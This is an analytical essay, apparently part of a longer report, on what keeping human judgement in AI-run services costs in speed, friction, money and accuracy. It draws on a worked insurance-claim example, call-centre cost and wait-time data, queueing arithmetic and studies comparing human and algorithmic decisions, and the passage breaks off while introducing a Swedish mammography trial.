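# The costs of keeping human judgement in AI-run services: slower service, friction and less personalisation

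## What does it mean to keep human judgement central, and what does it cost?

Companies, hospitals, employers and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the work that clerks, agents and officials used to do. AI systems answer customers' questions, rank job applicants, help to sort patients by urgency, score credit applicants and choose what appears in a social media feed. Keeping human judgement central means leaving some of these decisions to people, or giving people effective power to check and change them, even where AI could decide alone. This can raise costs, slow the service, demand more effort from customers, make the service suit them less well and sometimes lead to more mistakes.

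Service designers do not always realise they have a choice to make. *Design for Human Autonomy* (2025), a white paper from the Dutch research institute Delft Design for Values, contrasts autonomy with the values designers usually work with, such as efficiency, comfort and safety. Designers may treat autonomy as a fact about people, and so never consider it as an ideal that a design can support or damage.

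### Whose agency?

Human agency is people's ability to make, understand and change the decisions that shape their lives. Philosophers often use the narrower idea of autonomy, which *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. The paper sets two conditions for autonomy. The first is competence, which covers the mental capacities behind practical reasoning, such as memory, planning and self-control. Someone who cannot follow a refusal letter has a problem of competence. The second is authenticity, which requires that a person's motives and values are their own, undistorted by outside influence. This condition is compromised when a recommendation system bends someone's tastes without their noticing.

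Research on AI and autonomy covers both people who make decisions with AI's help, such as doctors and judges, and people who live with the results, such as patients and prisoners seeking parole. It matters which group a proposal would help. A benefits officer who takes the final say back from a computer gains a decision right, meaning the authority to make a particular choice, but the applicant may gain nothing. If a human clerk reads from a script and can neither explain a refusal nor change it, the customer has no more say than with a chatbot. The customer could have more say with a chatbot that gives reasons for its decision, accepts new evidence and passes the case to someone with authority.

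The futurist Tracey Follows, in *The Essays*, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection of expert answers about life with AI, asks that people be able to understand, challenge and override automated decisions that affect them. The ethicist Evelyn Tauchnitz (2026) asks for more, arguing that freedom also includes shaping the options on offer and questioning the terms of the system. Few human-run services have ever given people that much say. Another contributor, in *What I learned building a local hub in a global shift*, draws on discussions with students, companies and public bodies, and found people willing to use AI but far less willing to have it evaluate them silently. This is one organiser's impression rather than a survey result, but it draws attention to the people being evaluated, whom debates about "human control" often overlook.

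### One insurance claim, four arrangements

Suppose water ruins Marta's kitchen floor, and she claims £4,000 from her home insurer. Her policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. She reports that the pipe burst on a Tuesday, but her photographs show staining around it that could be months old.

Suppose first that a person provides the service. An adjuster visits, looks at the pipe, listens to Marta and decides. Marta has to wait, because an adjuster can inspect only one kitchen at a time, and she has to be at home for the visit. The adjuster's wages raise the insurer's costs, and customers bear some share of the increase through higher premiums. Economists call this share the pass-through. The service may also be less personalised, because the adjuster can respond to what Marta says but cannot hold thousands of similar claims in mind. Personalisation here means adjusting a service, ranking,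 price or answer to one person using data about that person. Adjusters also make errors, because they get tired and one may be stricter than another. If company policy obliges the adjuster to refuse every claim with old staining, Marta bears all these disadvantages even though talking to the adjuster could never have changed the result.

An insurer can instead have AI handle every claim first and offer a person to customers who ask for one. The AI system assesses Marta's photographs and refuses her claim within a minute. Customers with simple claims get quick answers, and the insurer needs fewer staff. But people like Marta must find out how to reach a person, wait in a queue and explain the leak again. Some will give up, and if the refusal was wrong, it will go uncorrected. Laws that guarantee access to a person, such as California's customer service law, are relevant to this approach.

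Friction is any extra time, step or effort between wanting something and getting it. Marta meets friction when she has to enter the date of the leak on a form before an adjuster rings her back, though the form may save her a second call. Sludge is friction that serves the organisation imposing it and not the person who bears it, as when the insurer hides its telephone number so that fewer customers persist after a refusal.

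In human review, a person checks a decision that an AI system has made or proposed, before or after it takes effect. The timing determines who waits. If a reviewer checks every refusal before it goes out, everyone the AI system would refuse has to wait, including people whose claims clearly don't qualify. If a reviewer steps in only after a complaint, Marta gets her refusal at once but has to live with a ruined floor until someone reviews her claim. Either way, the insurer pays for the reviewer's time, though the AI system can keep tailoring the service as before.

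Buijsman and colleagues explain that reviewers find it hard to catch errors because AI systems mostly lack warning signs. Radiologists learn to spot when a scan is going wrong. They can see when a patient fails to hold their breath, for example, and pause the machine. A person reviewing AI outputs has little to prompt a switch from routine acceptance to close scrutiny, so some reviewers accept wrong outputs and others reject correct ones. Alf Rehn, a professor of innovation at the University of Southern Denmark, insists in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection that human review "is not a checkbox; it's a real pause". That pause takes paid staff time, which gives an insurer trying to control costs a reason to make review a formality.

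Finally, the user may make a choice that AI could have made. Marta cannot rule on her own claim, because that decision belongs to the insurer. But the insurer might offer her a reduced sum today, a repair by its own builder, or the chance to contest the refusal with a plumber's report that she pays for. An AI system could pick for her by predicting what similar customers prefer. If she picks for herself, the insurer needs hardly any extra staff and the price barely changes, but she has to read the terms and compare the offers. She may also end up with a settlement that suits her less well than the system's choice would have, for instance because she paid for a report that seldom changes the outcome. This arrangement gives her the most direct control over the choice, but it also requires the most effort from her while she is dealing with a flooded kitchen.

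*Coping means treating AI not as a gadget but as governance* (Christoph, 2026) lists insurance, credit, hiring and eligibility for benefits among the fields where AI acts as a gatekeeper and errors can reshape someone's life chances. An insurer could reasonably leave small, undisputed claims to AI and send contested ones like Marta's to a person with the power to pay them.

### Terms for measuring the costs

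To compare a lost afternoon with a higher premium, economists usually put a money value on the afternoon. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. If Marta would pay up to £15 to have an adjuster decide her claim instead of an AI system, her willingness to pay for the adjuster is £15. Willingness to wait is the same measure in time, which for Marta might be three extra days. The value of time connects the two measures. It is the money a person would accept to wait an hour longer, or pay to wait an hour less. Someone who would pay £6 to escape half an hour on hold values that time at £12 an hour.

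Researchers can learn such figures by asking people what they would choose (their stated preferences) or by watching what they choose when the choice has real consequences (their revealed preferences). Marta can say in a survey that she always wants a human, since her answer doesn't commit her to paying for one, and then buy the cheaper policy without one. Revealed preferences are limited too, because they show only what people picked from the options they were offered. If a customer never saw a policy with a human adjuster, her choice doesn't show whether she wanted one.

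An externality is a harm or benefit of someone's choice that falls on other people. When Marta asks for a person, the next caller waits longer. If her appeal exposes a fault in how the AI system assesses water stains, later claimants benefit. She has little reason to consider either effect when she decides how much effort to make, so the total that individuals would pay for a human can differ from the value to society.

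### Who would accept these costs, and why

Much of the recent argument for slowing AI down with human judgement appears in a canvass of experts by Elon University in North Carolina. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 technologists, academics and policy specialists to take part. Between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026, 386 people answered at least one question, and 251 answered an open-ended one. The sample was not scientific, because the organisers chose whom to invite, invitees could pass the link on, and most of those approached did not answer. The percentages therefore describe only the people who replied, not experts in general or the public.

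Of those who replied, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years, and 56% expected it to influence, guide or control "most" or "nearly all" human activity and decisions by then. 31% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with this, 32% expected the reverse, and 33% expected equal amounts of each. Anderson and Rainie report that respondents worried most about the loss of human agency. The essay prompt may have encouraged that emphasis, since it included questions about which capacities people must cultivate for "resilience" and what new vulnerabilities might arise. None of the published questions covered whether people should accept slower or less personalised service, so the canvass is useful for the reasons given in its essays, not as evidence that the 386 experts favour that trade-off.

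Rehn argues that judgement decays without use. Workers let AI write the email, then the report, then the rationale for the decision, until their job is to click "approve" on systems they no longer understand. Nobody notices the decay because output stays high. Rehn proposes "deliberate friction" and "craft zones" where people work without automation. Rehn concedes that efficiency doesn't justify these zones, but defends them because they preserve skill, taste and agency. Helen Edwards, an AI researcher whom Anderson and Rainie quote, similarly wants organisations to leave some decisions unoptimised even when they could optimise them, and students to struggle with a problem before AI helps.

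Tauchnitz argues on political grounds that some friction protects people. People change bad conditions partly because those conditions frustrate them. In this view, an AI system that smooths over every irritation can help people cope with surveillance or unaccountable decisions that they ought to resist, and each small adjustment seems tolerable by itself. Christoph asks for something narrower, whose cost is easier to estimate. He wants appeals, clear criteria and meaningful human review where AI influences access to jobs, credit, housing, healthcare or justice. Marta's insurer could meet this demand without putting an adjuster on every claim. It is much harder to say when an employer has kept enough craft zones.

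The writer Maggie Jackson, also in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection, does not see friction as a drawback. She cites a study in which new users of a meditation app preferred a version with compulsory beginner tutorials to one that let them start at once.

Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, doubts that people will choose any of this for themselves. Companies are building AI into nearly every digital system, and people may accept it for its "perceived convenience" before they deliberate about it. If so, heavy use of AI services will be weak evidence that people prefer them to the alternatives.

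### Convenience as a source of freedom

Agency is also an argument for handing tasks to AI. People have limited time and attention, so handing over dull or difficult tasks leaves them more of both for the things they care about. Buijsman and colleagues accept a version of this argument. In many cases, they argue, depending on technology lowers a person's autonomy in one task but raises their overall power to reach larger goals. For example, a programmer who relies on an AI assistant may lose some ability to write code alone, but produce better code with the assistant than they did before they used it.

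Christoph adds that AI can help people deal with bureaucracy, translate documents and plan, and that many will have good guidance always available for the first time in their lives. Where professionals are scarce, the realistic alternative to an AI adviser may be no adviser. Even Tauchnitz grants that AI can lower barriers to access and reduce mental load. The internet pioneer Doc Searls goes further in *AI is the world's largest Magic 8 Ball*, where he says people need personal AI that works for them and not for a company to meet the challenges of digital life.

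Marta's claim shows how strong this argument can be. If she works nights and struggles with the language of her policy, an AI assistant that explains the exclusion clause and drafts her appeal in ten minutes may give her more say than an adjuster who answers the phone only during office hours. She would lose some of that say if every customer had to deal with a person first.

The disagreement is about which abilities people can safely hand over. Buijsman and colleagues worry little about people losing skill in coding or mental arithmetic, and a good deal more about them losing skill in making decisions and control over their own values. Tauchnitz argues that comfort also weakens the wish to take a decision back, but the essay offers no measurements of how people adapt. Defenders of convenience also assume, without testing it, that people spend the time they save on choices that matter to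 them. Marta loses little agency by letting AI draft the appeal if she can still read the letter, strike out a sentence she thinks is untrue and insist that someone at the insurer answer it.

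## How much slower and dearer is service by people?

If Marta insists that a person at the insurer answer her appeal, she has to wait for that person and the insurer has to pay them. According to published figures, a conversation with staff costs several times as much as an automated one, and callers to some public phone lines wait half an hour on average. Most of the organisations that publish such figures have something to sell or a target to meet, so it helps to know who produced each one.

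### The price of a conversation

ContactBabel's *Voice AI in the Contact Centre* reports one of the widest gaps in cost. It puts the average phone call to a US contact centre at $7.16 and a self-service conversation with voice AI at roughly $0.40, which is 94% less. ContactBabel is a research firm that advises sellers of call-centre technology, and it released these numbers to promote a white paper in favour of voice AI.

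Gartner, a research company that sells advice to managers, reports higher costs than ContactBabel for both staffed service and self-service. Gartner's *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024) gives a median of $13.50 for a contact with staff, whether by phone, chat or email, and $1.84 for self-service. Staff therefore cost about seven times as much as self-service in Gartner's data and eighteen times as much in ContactBabel's. No single ratio applies to all companies, because they differ in where their agents work, how long calls last and which overheads they include. Both comparisons are per contact, so they leave out the customer's time and count a conversation that solved nothing the same as one that solved the problem.

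### Waiting times and opening hours

Private companies rarely publish their waiting times, so the best evidence comes from public bodies that auditors can inspect. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025) is an audit of the US agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, carried out by its own inspector general at a senator's request. Staff answer the national line from 8 am to 7 pm on weekdays, or 55 of the week's 168 hours, while the automated services generally run around the clock. In the year to September 2025 the line received about 94 million calls. Automation handled 37% of them and staff handled 35%. Callers abandoned 25%, and 3% got a busy signal.

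The agency's headline wait for that year was 15 minutes. The inspector general confirmed that the agency had calculated this average correctly, but it understates how long callers waited because the agency counts everyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Most people who reached staff did so through a callback. In January 2025, the worst month, the headline wait was 30 minutes, while callers who stayed on the line waited 1 hour 40 minutes on average and those who chose a callback waited 2 hours 32 minutes. By September, the headline wait had dropped to 7 minutes, the wait on hold to 19 minutes and the wait for a callback to 62 minutes.

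The US tax service, the IRS, also published a flattering figure, reporting that 73% of callers got through to staff in the 2026 filing season. That figure covers only some of its lines and excludes people who hang up before joining a queue. The National Taxpayer Advocate (2026), whose office sits inside the IRS but reports to Congress independently, counted every call. Staff answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, or 21%, and the average hold was 14 minutes, up from 8 the year before. Some of the other callers got what they wanted from a recording, so 21% is not a success rate. But people calling to arrange instalments for tax they could not pay in full waited 45 minutes on average, and staff answered fewer than a third of their calls.

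Canada's tax agency did worse, with its average wait doubling in a year to 31 minutes, according to *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada. The agency answered 18% of calls within 15 minutes, against a target of 65%. In Britain, by contrast, the average wait at the tax authority, HMRC, fell from almost 19 minutes to under 13 in a year, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants. HMRC (2026) gives an average of 11 minutes for April to July 2026.

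| Phone line | Period | Published average wait | Calls that staff answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax | Filing season 2026 | 14 minutes | 21% |
| US social security | Year to September 2025 | 15 minutes | 35% |
| Canadian tax | Year to March 2025 | 31 minutes | 32% |
| UK tax | April to July 2026 | 11 minutes | 60% |

People respond quickly on some channels. HMRC's webchat advisers took about two minutes to reply, compared with eleven on the phone. Some waits also have little to do with a shortage of staff. In 2025 the computer maker HP imposed a compulsory 15-minute wait on callers, hoping to push them towards its online services (Mitchell, 2026, *California Lawmaker Proposes 5-Minute Human Customer Support Rule for Big Businesses*). HP dropped the policy after its agents complained about angry customers. That wait was sludge and should not be counted as a drawback of human service.

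### Who solves more problems?

The figures seem to conflict on whether digital services or people solve more problems at the first attempt. At HMRC, 87% of people who used digital services between April and July 2026 finished what they came to do in one go, compared with 73% on webchat and 62% by phone. Talkdesk, which sells contact-centre software, reports the reverse for its market. People settled 74% of incoming calls and 81% of live chats at the first contact, while fully automated digital service settled 51%. Talkdesk uses the gap to argue that companies should buy better AI agents. HMRC aims to make at least 90% of customer interactions digital by 2029–30.

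Both sets of figures can be right, because the channels receive different problems. People go online to check a tax code but phone when a late father's tax record is wrong. HMRC research cited by ICAEW found that complex cases still lead people to call the helplines. Finding out whether AI or people solve more problems would require assigning similar customers to each at random, which neither HMRC nor Talkdesk did.

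Reported resolution rates also depend on who is surveyed. Of the social security callers who completed a survey after speaking to staff, 87% said the first contact had resolved their issue, but callers who dealt only with automation never got the survey. When ICAEW and the Chartered Institute of Taxation had accountants record their dealings with HMRC over six weeks, the accountants fully resolved their query in only 34% of the cases where they got through. Accountants bring harder questions than most taxpayers, and their professional bodies were campaigning for better service.

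### Why short waits are expensive

Suppose a company receives 100 calls an hour, each lasting six minutes on average. It needs more than ten agents, even though ten working nonstop could handle those 600 minutes of conversation. Calls come in clusters, and ten agents have no spare capacity to make up for the time they spend idle between clusters, so the queue keeps growing.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges early in the twentieth century, and call-centre planners still use his formula, known as Erlang C. Let *a* be the workload, measured as the number of agents the calls would keep constantly busy (here 10), *N* the number of agents on duty and *h* the average length of a call. The chance that a caller has to wait at all is

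C = T ÷ (S + T)

where T = (a^N ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − a), and S is the sum of a^k ÷ k! for every whole number k from 0 to N − 1. S represents all the situations in which at least one agent is free, and T all those in which every agent is busy. The chance of waiting longer than a time *t* is then

P(wait > t) = C × e^(−(N − a) × t ÷ h)

With 11 agents, S is about 12,842 and T about 27,557, so C is 0.682 and roughly two callers in three have to wait. For a wait of more than 15 minutes, the exponential term is e^(−2.5), or 0.082. Multiplying this by C gives the share of callers who wait that long, 5.6%. With a twelfth agent, C falls to 0.449 and the exponential term to e^(−5), or 0.0067, so the share falls to 0.3%.

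| Calls an hour | Agents | Agents' idle time | Average wait | Callers waiting over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 9% | 4 min 6 s | 5.6% |
| 100 | 12 | 17% | 1 min 21 s | 0.3% |
| 100 | 13 | 23% | 34 s | under 0.1% |
| 130 | 14 | 7% | 4 min 17 s | 5.9% |
| 130 | 15 | 13% | 1 min 29 s | 0.3% |

In every hour worked, the twelfth agent saves callers a total of about 4.5 hours of waiting, the thirteenth about 1.3 hours and a fourteenth only half an hour, though each costs the company the same wage. A company that wants nobody to wait has to pay agents to sit idle some of the time. The IRS used to set high targets for answering calls on its main lines, and staff on those lines spent over a million hours a year waiting for the phone to ring while letters from taxpayers piled up. The National Taxpayer Advocate, among others, recommended lower targets, and reports that when the IRS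 agreed, this helped many people whose letters would otherwise have gone unanswered.

Larger teams need fewer agents per call for the same average wait, because any free agent can take the next call. By the same formula, a company with 1,000 calls an hour needs about 103 agents to match ten separate teams of 12, or 120 agents in all. A small insurer therefore pays more per call than a large one for equally prompt service.

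Erlang C assumes that call volumes are steady, that every agent can handle every call and that nobody hangs up. Real callers do hang up, which shortens the queue for everyone behind them. On the Canadian line, staffing fell below the workload for long periods. Between 2023–24 and 2024–25, the number of calls rose by 30% and the number of agents fell by 22%. The queue did not grow endlessly, because callers abandoned 7.6 million calls and the agency sent another 8.6 million to automated services without offering a person. Two years earlier, the agency had 7,782 agents instead of 4,547 and answered 70% of calls within 15 minutes, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada.

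Adding staff shortens waits. In July 2025 the US Social Security Administration began having about 1,000 field-office employees answer its national phone line each day. That increased the number of people available to take calls by nearly a quarter, and the headline wait fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 within a month. On the days they answered calls, those employees could not serve visitors to their own offices. The agency said it had seen no major problems at those offices, but the inspector general did not check that claim.

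### What if more people ask for a human?

Lawmakers have begun to include limits on waiting in rules that guarantee access to a person, and such rules would affect demand as well as supply. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI regulation would increase "assisted service volume", the number of contacts that people handle, by 30% by 2028. Gartner expects customers who know they can easily reach a person to ask for one at the outset and bypass the AI. Mitchell's trade-press account gives the increase as "as much as 30%". Neither version is a forecast about jobs, though both are easy to misread as one. Gartner adds that companies may have to keep or rehire agents, possibly in larger numbers or at higher salaries, and that customers will face long waits if they don't.

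In the example above, a 30% rise means 130 calls an hour and a workload of 13. The 12 agents who gave good service before could no longer keep up. The company would need 15 to get the share of callers waiting over 15 minutes back to about 0.3%, so its staffing would rise by 25%, slightly less than demand. The effect on prices depends on how much of the added cost the company passes on to customers.

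The 30% figure is a judgement. Gartner's announcement gives no data or method for it, and the company sells advice to the managers whom the prediction would worry. CX Foundation (2026), which publishes news for the customer-service industry, expects the effect to fade as customers try AI and find that it works, much as they came to accept online banking. It expects the heaviest burden to fall on companies that had been using AI aggressively to keep callers away from staff. That seems plausible, since a company whose AI already satisfies most customers has fewer who would switch to a person.

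### Why the gap tends to widen

Human service can become more expensive every year even if nobody gets worse at it. The economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained this effect, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s, using the performing arts as their example. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did in the nineteenth century, but musicians' wages have risen many times over. If they hadn't, musicians would have left for industries where machinery raised each worker's output and employers could pay more. Wages across the economy follow productivity in the fastest-improving industries, so work that is hard to speed up becomes more expensive relative to everything else.

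An adjuster listening to Marta is in the same position as the quartet. Suppose an agent costs £25 an hour and spends six minutes on each call, so the labour costs £2.50 per call. If wages rise 2% a year faster than prices and calls stay the same length, that labour will cost about £3.71 in today's money after twenty years. An automated contact that costs 50p throughout would go from a fifth of the agent's cost to less than a seventh. The insurer would come under growing pressure to automate even though its agents were as good as ever.

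In Gartner (2019), a contact with staff cost an average of $8.01 and a self-service contact about $0.10. By Gartner's 2024 benchmark, the cost of a contact with staff had risen by 69%, while US consumer prices had risen by roughly a fifth. The 2019 figure is an average from a poll and the 2024 figure is a median, so the true increase may be smaller. The cost of self-service rose much faster, to $1.84, so a contact with staff went from about 80 times as expensive as self-service to about seven times. Automated service evidently doesn't stay cheap when companies use it for harder tasks.

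AI that drafts replies and summarises calls can also let each human agent help more customers, which slows the cost disease. But answered calls on the Canadian tax line lengthened from about 10 minutes in 2019–20 to 16 in 2024–25, probably partly because simple questions had moved online and left staff with the difficult ones. If AI makes most things cheaper, a society can afford to spend more on human attention, because the cost disease raises the relative price of that attention without making anyone poorer. If AI instead pushed down the wages of service workers, that relative price would rise more slowly or fall.

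### When AI is not faster or cheaper

The comparison of $0.40 with $7.16 holds only if the AI finishes the job. When it doesn't, the company pays for both the AI and a person. If AI takes every contact first, the average cost is the cost of the AI plus the cost of a person multiplied by the share of contacts the AI doesn't resolve. Gartner's *What Successful Organizations Get Right About Self-Service* (2024) reports that self-service resolved 41% of issues on average, according to the managers in charge of it. At Gartner's prices, the average cost is $1.84 + 0.59 × $13.50, or about $9.80. This is 27% less than sending everyone to a person, whereas the saving would be 86% if self-service resolved every issue. If customers have to explain everything again and their calls take a fifth longer as a result, the saving falls to about 16%.

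These are still savings. At these prices, AI costs only 14% as much as a person, so putting it first saves money whenever it solves more than 14% of problems. Today's AI systems are much more capable than the self-service of early 2024, and every additional problem they solve increases the saving.

The same arithmetic applies to customers' time. A phone call to HMRC takes about 28 minutes, including the wait. If a five-minute exchange with AI solved half of all queries, the average would fall to 19 minutes, but people whose queries it didn't solve would spend 33. These would tend to be people with unusual problems, who already have the hardest time.

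Some customers give up after the AI fails and never reach a person. If a third of the customers it fails do so, the company's average cost in the example at Gartner's prices drops from about $9.80 to $7.15, although the AI has solved no more problems. Mitchell criticises the industry for judging AI by "containment", the share of contacts that never reach staff, because a customer who abandons a claim in frustration counts as contained.

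Automated services can create calls as well as reduce them. In a sample of recorded calls to the Canadian tax agency, 45% of questions about people's accounts concerned trouble with the agency's self-service online portal. The agency's chatbot, Charlie, cost C$18 million, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025), and answered two of the auditors' six test questions correctly. Publicly available AI tools got five of the six right. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, but the difference suggests that Charlie did badly more because it was an ageing product, launched in 2020, than because it used AI. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the Canada Revenue Agency promised a generative AI chatbot that would draw on 18,000 of its web pages.

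A queue can shorten without more automation. From October to April 2025–26, self-service on the national line handled 13.2 million callers, down from 24.7 million in the same months a year earlier, according to SSA data. Agents served 22.9 million, up from 17.5 million, and the headline wait fell from 20 minutes to 8. A fall in total calls helped, as a change in the law had caused a surge the year before.

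AI's running costs may rise too. In January, Gartner forecast that by 2030 generative AI would cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves. Many companies pay less than that for an agent overseas, so AI would save them no money even if it never failed. Gartner expects data centres to become more expensive, AI suppliers to stop selling below cost, and companies to give AI more complex tasks that use more computing. Call Centre Helper's *Gartner GenAI Cost Forecast Sparks Industry Pushback* reports the objection that this forecast contradicts many of Gartner's earlier predictions, and that poor returns may be due more to suppliers who bear no responsibility for results. Call Centre Helper's *AI and Automation to Reshape Customer Service by 2028* raises another risk, that customers will send their own AI assistants to deal with companies. This could add to the bill because an assistant can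 easily contact an insurer ten times.

### Companies that brought people back

A few companies have backed away from replacing staff with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, while keeping the assistant for routine questions. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and withdrew them within weeks, after its union pointed out that calls were increasing.

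In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of the companies that attribute staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. Gartner names no companies, and argues that the wider economy, not just automation, influenced most of the recent cuts. If so, some of the rehiring will also depend on the economy and will be little evidence of whether AI could do the work.

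Salesforce, which sells AI agents to other businesses, cut its own support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, according to CX Dive. Such deep cuts are less common than the publicity suggests. Gartner (2025) surveyed 321 customer-service managers in October and found that 20% had reduced their human staff because of AI, while 55% had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. For that larger group, AI had lowered the cost of serving each customer without removing the people a customer like Marta might ask for.

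## Are decisions better or worse when a person makes them?

If Marta waits long enough to reach an adjuster, the adjuster may spot that the AI system was wrong to refuse her claim. But adjusters also make mistakes. They wrongly refuse claims that AI would have paid, and pay for slow leaks that the policy excludes. A wrong refusal costs Marta £4,000, while a wrong payment costs the insurer and, through premiums, its other customers.

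### What people add and what they take away

People can discover facts that nobody entered in the data. An adjuster in Marta's kitchen might learn from a neighbour that the old staining came from a leak that a plumber fixed years ago. People can also recognise when a case is so unlike earlier ones that the usual pattern is a poor guide. If the adjuster gives reasons, Marta can answer them, and her answer may bring out evidence that changes the decision. Some people believe in a right to a human decision however accurate the alternative is.

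These advantages depend on what the person can see. In 2026 officials in the US state of Utah considered whether an AI system that renews prescriptions should have access to patients' health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access with the information that American doctors routinely have when they renew a prescription. That is a sensible baseline, because a doctor who can't see the record would also miss what is in it.

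People are also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that had claims adjusters value the same cases separately. Two adjusters' figures typically differed by 43%, so a customer's payout depended heavily on who handled the claim. Tiredness also affects decisions. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that American doctors' odds of prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first.

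AI systems don't get tired, but they can learn bias from past human decisions, and they tend to repeat their mistakes. An AI system that misreads water stains may do so on every customer's insurance claim, whereas different adjusters make different mistakes. The repeated error can do more damage before anyone notices it, though it may be easier to fix once someone does.

### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

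Adding a reviewer to an AI system can make decisions better or worse, and simple arithmetic shows which. Let *e* be the share of decisions the AI system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses. The share of wrong decisions after review is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Review therefore reduces errors only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f. Suppose the insurer's reviewer corrects half of the AI system's errors and wrongly reverses 4% of its correct decisions. The results for every 1,000 claims would be as follows.

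| AI's errors before review | Errors the reviewer corrects | Errors the reviewer introduces | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 |
| 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 |
| 20 | 10 | 39 | 49 |

The same reviewer, working just as carefully, prevents a third of the errors when the AI system is poor but more than doubles them when it is good. Review reduces errors overall only when the AI's own error rate is above about 7.4%. As AI improves, reviewers have to become more selective about when to overrule it, or they will add more errors than they prevent.

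However, counting all errors equally can hide important differences between them. If the insurer sends only refusals for review, the reviewer cannot wrongly refuse anyone the AI system would have paid. The reviewer might approve enough bad claims to raise the total number of errors, but fewer people in Marta's position would lose money they were owed.

### Judges and hiring managers

Two well-known studies from before generative AI compared people's judgement with statistical predictions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. To address this, the researchers used the fact that some judges release far more people than others despite seeing similar cases.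 They started with the defendants released by lenient judges, because these defendants' later behaviour was on record. An algorithm then chose which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges.

In simulations of New York bail decisions, an algorithm could cut crime by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42% without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated as the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed their court date.

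Judges could see things the algorithm couldn't, such as how a defendant behaved in court. But Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges were treating "noise" as signal, so the extra information appears to have misled them more than it helped. The study did not test how judges would decide if they had the algorithm's advice. Judges may also have had aims that the prediction left out, such as letting someone keep a job.

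Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times across 131 locations. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer. Managers could still choose a lower-scoring applicant over a higher-scoring one. The more often they did so, the sooner their hires tended to leave, even when managers had similar applicants. If these managers had been using valuable private knowledge, their hires should have stayed longer.

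The results suggest that some managers overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Some exceptions may still have been right, because the study compares managers' habits rather than individual decisions. Length of stay is also only one measure of a good hire.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI systems did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Many proposals for human review assume, by contrast, that the combination will outperform both. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

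The researchers measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Combining them raised performance by 0.46 where people were better than AI, but lowered it by 0.54 where AI was better.

One experiment in their analysis shows both patterns. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI system with 73%, but people using the AI system reached only 69%. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI system again 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the arithmetic above, this means they correct more errors and introduce fewer.

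The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers containing 1,955 results. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results where researchers had also measured AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, so more capable AI has evidently not removed the problem.

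Those 171 results may not be typical of the rest, and the experiments differ so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed work, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used weaker AI than today's. The earlier pattern suggests that giving a person the final say would now reduce accuracy more on tasks where AI has since overtaken people.

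Deciding when to leave people out is still hard, because applying the standard of "the better of the two" requires an organisation to know in advance which one is better, and the answer may vary from case to case. A more promising approach is to divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory and other features of the experiments might explain it.

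### Breast screening in Sweden

A large Swedish trial divided the work between AI and radiologists. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on 105,934 women whom the trial randomly assigned to this standard method or to screening with AI support. The AI system sorted the scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One or two radiologists then read each scan, depending on its risk.

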